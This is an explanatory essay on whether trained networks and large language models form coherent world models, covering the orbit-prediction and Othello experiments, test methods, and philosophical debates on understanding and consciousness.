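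Results also depend on the design of the network and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used four times as many layers for the same taxi problem and found that this helped considerably. It also changed the test so that it didn't require longer planning than the training routes had. Without this change, a network with a sound map might still give impossible directions because it plans badly.

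### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he knew their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects on Earth. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance.

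They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect. They then gave it a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should find this easy, since the force follows from

*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which ignores distance altogether.

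One difficulty in this test was that a planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the network couldn't work out every quantity in the formula from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving it two correct forces from each solar system in the test. A simple method recovered Newton's law every time when given the true masses and positions, but the network had to infer some of that information.

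Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced some of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute gravity.

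Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only two the reverse was true.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δ*t*,

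next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last movement. The final term adds gravity's pull. A network given only two positions has to compute that pull, but one given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone did not favor learning gravity.

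The network that fitted ellipses would have failed a test for Newton's law, yet it had a coherent inner model of a different kind. Whether that counts as a world model depends partly on what a world model is for. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes world models that explain a situation by representing its objects and mechanisms from those that researchers judge by how well they predict the future. Kepler's ellipses predict orbits well, but they wouldn't help anyone work out how a glass falls.

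### What each test detects

These experiments seem to disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Test | What a success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the next step is legal | The output usually follows the rules | Almost any step may be legal |
| Probe | The activations contain the information | The network may not use it |
| Edit | The output depends on the information | The network may not use it on other tasks |
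| Compression and distinction | The network treats the same situation consistently and tells different ones apart | How the network does this |
| Further training on a new task | The network can build on what it learned before | It may have a coherent model that the new task doesn't need |

An edit to the Othello network can succeed even though a test on a new task gives a less favourable result. The 2025 study trained networks to write out the whole Othello board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to do the task they had originally learned.

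### Large models in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that learned one narrow subject. Large language models learn from far more varied material, which might help them the way random routes helped the taxi network. But outside researchers usually can't inspect or retrain the leading models, because companies keep them private.

Vafa and colleagues ran some tests that need only a model's answers. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle they gave it when the clues fixed where everyone sat. When the clues left several arrangements open, it often judged the same new statement differently depending on how the earlier clues were worded, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. In 2025, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and asked for the remaining forces. The models mostly did poorly, but the researchers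 hadn't told them that the numbers were forces, so a model that knew Newton's law also had to guess that it applied.

Researchers in 2026 have more often asked models to write out a world model. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models turn descriptions of games and other situations into formal rules that a computer could run. For the games with a reference version, 134 of 135 sets of rules were valid, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Some of the others may be reasonable alternatives, since one description can often support several sets of rules, but rules that run without errors can still misrepresent the game.

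*World Agent* (2026) tested whether eight models could keep a simulated world consistent as events unfolded. The models did worse as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and all eight were weakest at checking what caused what. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), language models are unreliable at simulating text-based worlds when given only instructions, but much better after further training on the task.

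These tests don't measure inner models directly. A cyclist can't write down the rule for steering into a fall, and a language model might likewise predict well without being able to state the rules. It could also write good rules by copying published ones. The tests do suggest that leading models can't reliably produce a complete and consistent account of a new situation on request.

### One model or many local rules?

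The alternative to a coherent world model is a collection of local rules that each work in a limited range of cases. A driver could cross a city with rules such as "at the station, turn left for the museum" without knowing how the streets connect. With enough rules, the driver would rarely get lost on familiar journeys, but a closed road could leave them with no rule to follow.

Even the Othello network shows signs of using local rules. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, it often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simple rule about an empty square and its neighbours may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its late-game predictions to match, so it seems to use both the board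 and some shortcuts.

The difference between the two is also a matter of degree. The taxi network trained on random routes failed the compression test half the time, but it could handle almost any detour. A set of rules that covers every street without conflicts works as well as a map. A coherent model is better at adapting to something new, because one change, such as closing a bridge, affects every route that crosses it.

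It isn't clear that people have a single coherent model either. Infants learn about height separately for screens, containers and covers. Adults often predict the wrong path for a ball leaving a curved tube but the right one for water leaving a hose. They also rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, an inconsistency much like GPT-4's on the seating puzzles. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) argues that detailed mental simulation is demanding and that a rough or partial model is good enough for most tasks.

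This weakens the argument that inconsistent mistakes show that a model lacks understanding. The taxi network still differs from people, who don't usually start giving directions along nonexistent streets after a single detour. But Vafa and colleagues compared their networks with a perfect map rather than with people, so nobody knows how human drivers would score on the same measures.

### Would a world model be understanding?

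Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a language model with an accurate and coherent inner model of falling objects would understand them. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) surveyed the dispute over whether language models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in a humanlike way. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they concluded that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, and that machines might have a different mode from people.

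Yildirim and Paul distinguish *instrumental knowledge* from *worldly knowledge*. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to do a wide range of tasks well. A language model gains it by inferring from the text what kind of task it faces, such as translating or summarising, and responding accordingly. Worldly knowledge also requires a model of the things themselves, with a structure that matches theirs. A person with worldly knowledge can consider how a ball and a box would move, and so tell that it is easier to balance the ball on the box than the box on the ball.

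GPT-4 gave the right answer to that question in all ten attempts. But when Yildirim and Paul asked about a sphere and a cube, it usually said that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. The shapes were the same, so a model reasoning about the objects should have given the same answer. GPT-4 may have been choosing the more familiar phrase. Because it is several generations old, the example is more useful as a test method than as evidence about current models. Researchers can reword a question without changing the physics, then change the physics while keeping nearly the same wording.

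Yildirim and Paul think language models could gain some worldly knowledge. A model is too small to store all its training text, so it has to compress the text, and the most efficient way may be to represent the process that produced it, which for descriptions of falling objects includes how the objects fell. The Othello network shows that this can happen. But it was trained on millions of games in which each square had its own symbol, whereas writers describe the physical world unevenly and in words that don't correspond neatly to its parts. Yildirim and Paul therefore expect most of a language model's knowledge to be instrumental, with limited worldly knowledge.

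In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. They argue that Yildirim and Paul treat these systems as agents when they are only models, and they also object to the proposal's treatment of causal understanding. The distinction between agents and models has some force. People say that a forecaster knows rain is coming, but they rarely say so of the weather program the forecaster uses, even though it contains a detailed model of the storm.

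This objection is about what kind of thing can have knowledge. It doesn't predict that a language model will fail any particular test, so better test results can't answer it. It is also harder to apply to the models of 2026 than to earlier chatbots, because models now choose experiments, play unfamiliar games and correct a robot's mistakes. Someone could reply that these systems still have nothing at stake in the outcome, but that reply adds a further condition on being an agent, which would need its own defence.

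Critics also sometimes dismiss language models as "just" predictors of the next word. Hussain, Mata and Wulff reply in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that this doesn't identify which critical ability the models lack. The Othello network illustrates their point, since it was trained only to predict the next move and developed a representation of the board by learning to do so. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, which may be why new experiments seldom settle them.

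Gupta and Pruthi (2026) raise a different problem in *Beyond World Models*. A system could track everything that happens and still not understand why. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and knocks over the first. The falling dominoes set off a series of tests for divisors, and one particular domino falls only if a test finds a divisor.

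That domino never falls. An observer with a perfect model of the dominoes could explain that its neighbours never fell, and neither did theirs. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any domino. Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematical proofs, which a student can check step by step without seeing why the steps come in that order. Likewise, someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that he proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

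One could reply that a world model could include abstract facts, such as whether a number is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this would make the theory impossible to refute, because its supporters could explain any failure by adding another abstract fact to the model. This is a fair criticism of the general theory but less so of particular claims, which researchers could test by probing a network for information about whether a number is prime, editing that information, and seeing whether the network's predictions change. Liu and colleagues have already used probes to distinguish a network that represented ellipses from one that represented forces.

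Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that AI systems can't understand. Their standard is also higher than everyday physical understanding requires. Most people can predict what a flush toilet will do but can't explain how it works, and a four-year-old who reaches for a falling glass has no theory of gravity. A model could match people's everyday understanding of objects and still fall short of a physicist's understanding of why objects behave as they do.

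### Consciousness is a separate question

Understanding in any of these senses concerns what a system can represent, predict or explain, while consciousness concerns whether it has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. A navigation app can have an accurate map, yet no one supposes that it has experiences, and a newborn baby may well feel pain while knowing very little about the world. The two are easy to confuse because people who understand something often have a feeling of understanding it.

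Several objections to the idea that language models have physical understanding are also objections to the idea that they are conscious. One is that they lack senses and a body. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers is somewhat sceptical that consciousness requires either. In his view, a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything could still have conscious thoughts, though its consciousness would be limited. Developers could also address the objection by connecting language models to images and robot bodies, or to virtual bodies in simulated worlds, which are easier to work with.

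Chalmers considers another possible objection to the view that language models are conscious, which is that they lack a world model. Critics argue that they only process the statistics of text. He replies that a system's training goal doesn't determine what it does after training. Evolution favoured whatever helped animals survive and reproduce, and this produced abilities such as vision and planning. Similarly, training to predict text may produce world models if they improve the predictions. This reply removes a reason to deny that language models are conscious, but it isn't evidence that they are.

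Theories of consciousness are mostly not about how accurate a system's world model is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a computer can be conscious only if consciousness depends on carrying out the right computations, whatever the system is made of. Theories that accept this view of consciousness differ on which computations are required. Recurrent processing theory requires signals to loop back through the network, global workspace theory requires a limited store of information that many parts of the system can use at once, and higher-order theories require the system to represent its own mental states.

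Information passes through a language model's layers in one direction while it produces each word or part of a word, which counts against consciousness on the first of these theories. The evidence on the second, global workspace theory, may be changing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a paper from the same year by Gurnee and colleagues, whose title states that "verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models". If they are right, supporters of the theory would have some reason to take consciousness in these models more seriously. We still wouldn't know whether the information in that workspace included anything accurate about how a glass falls.
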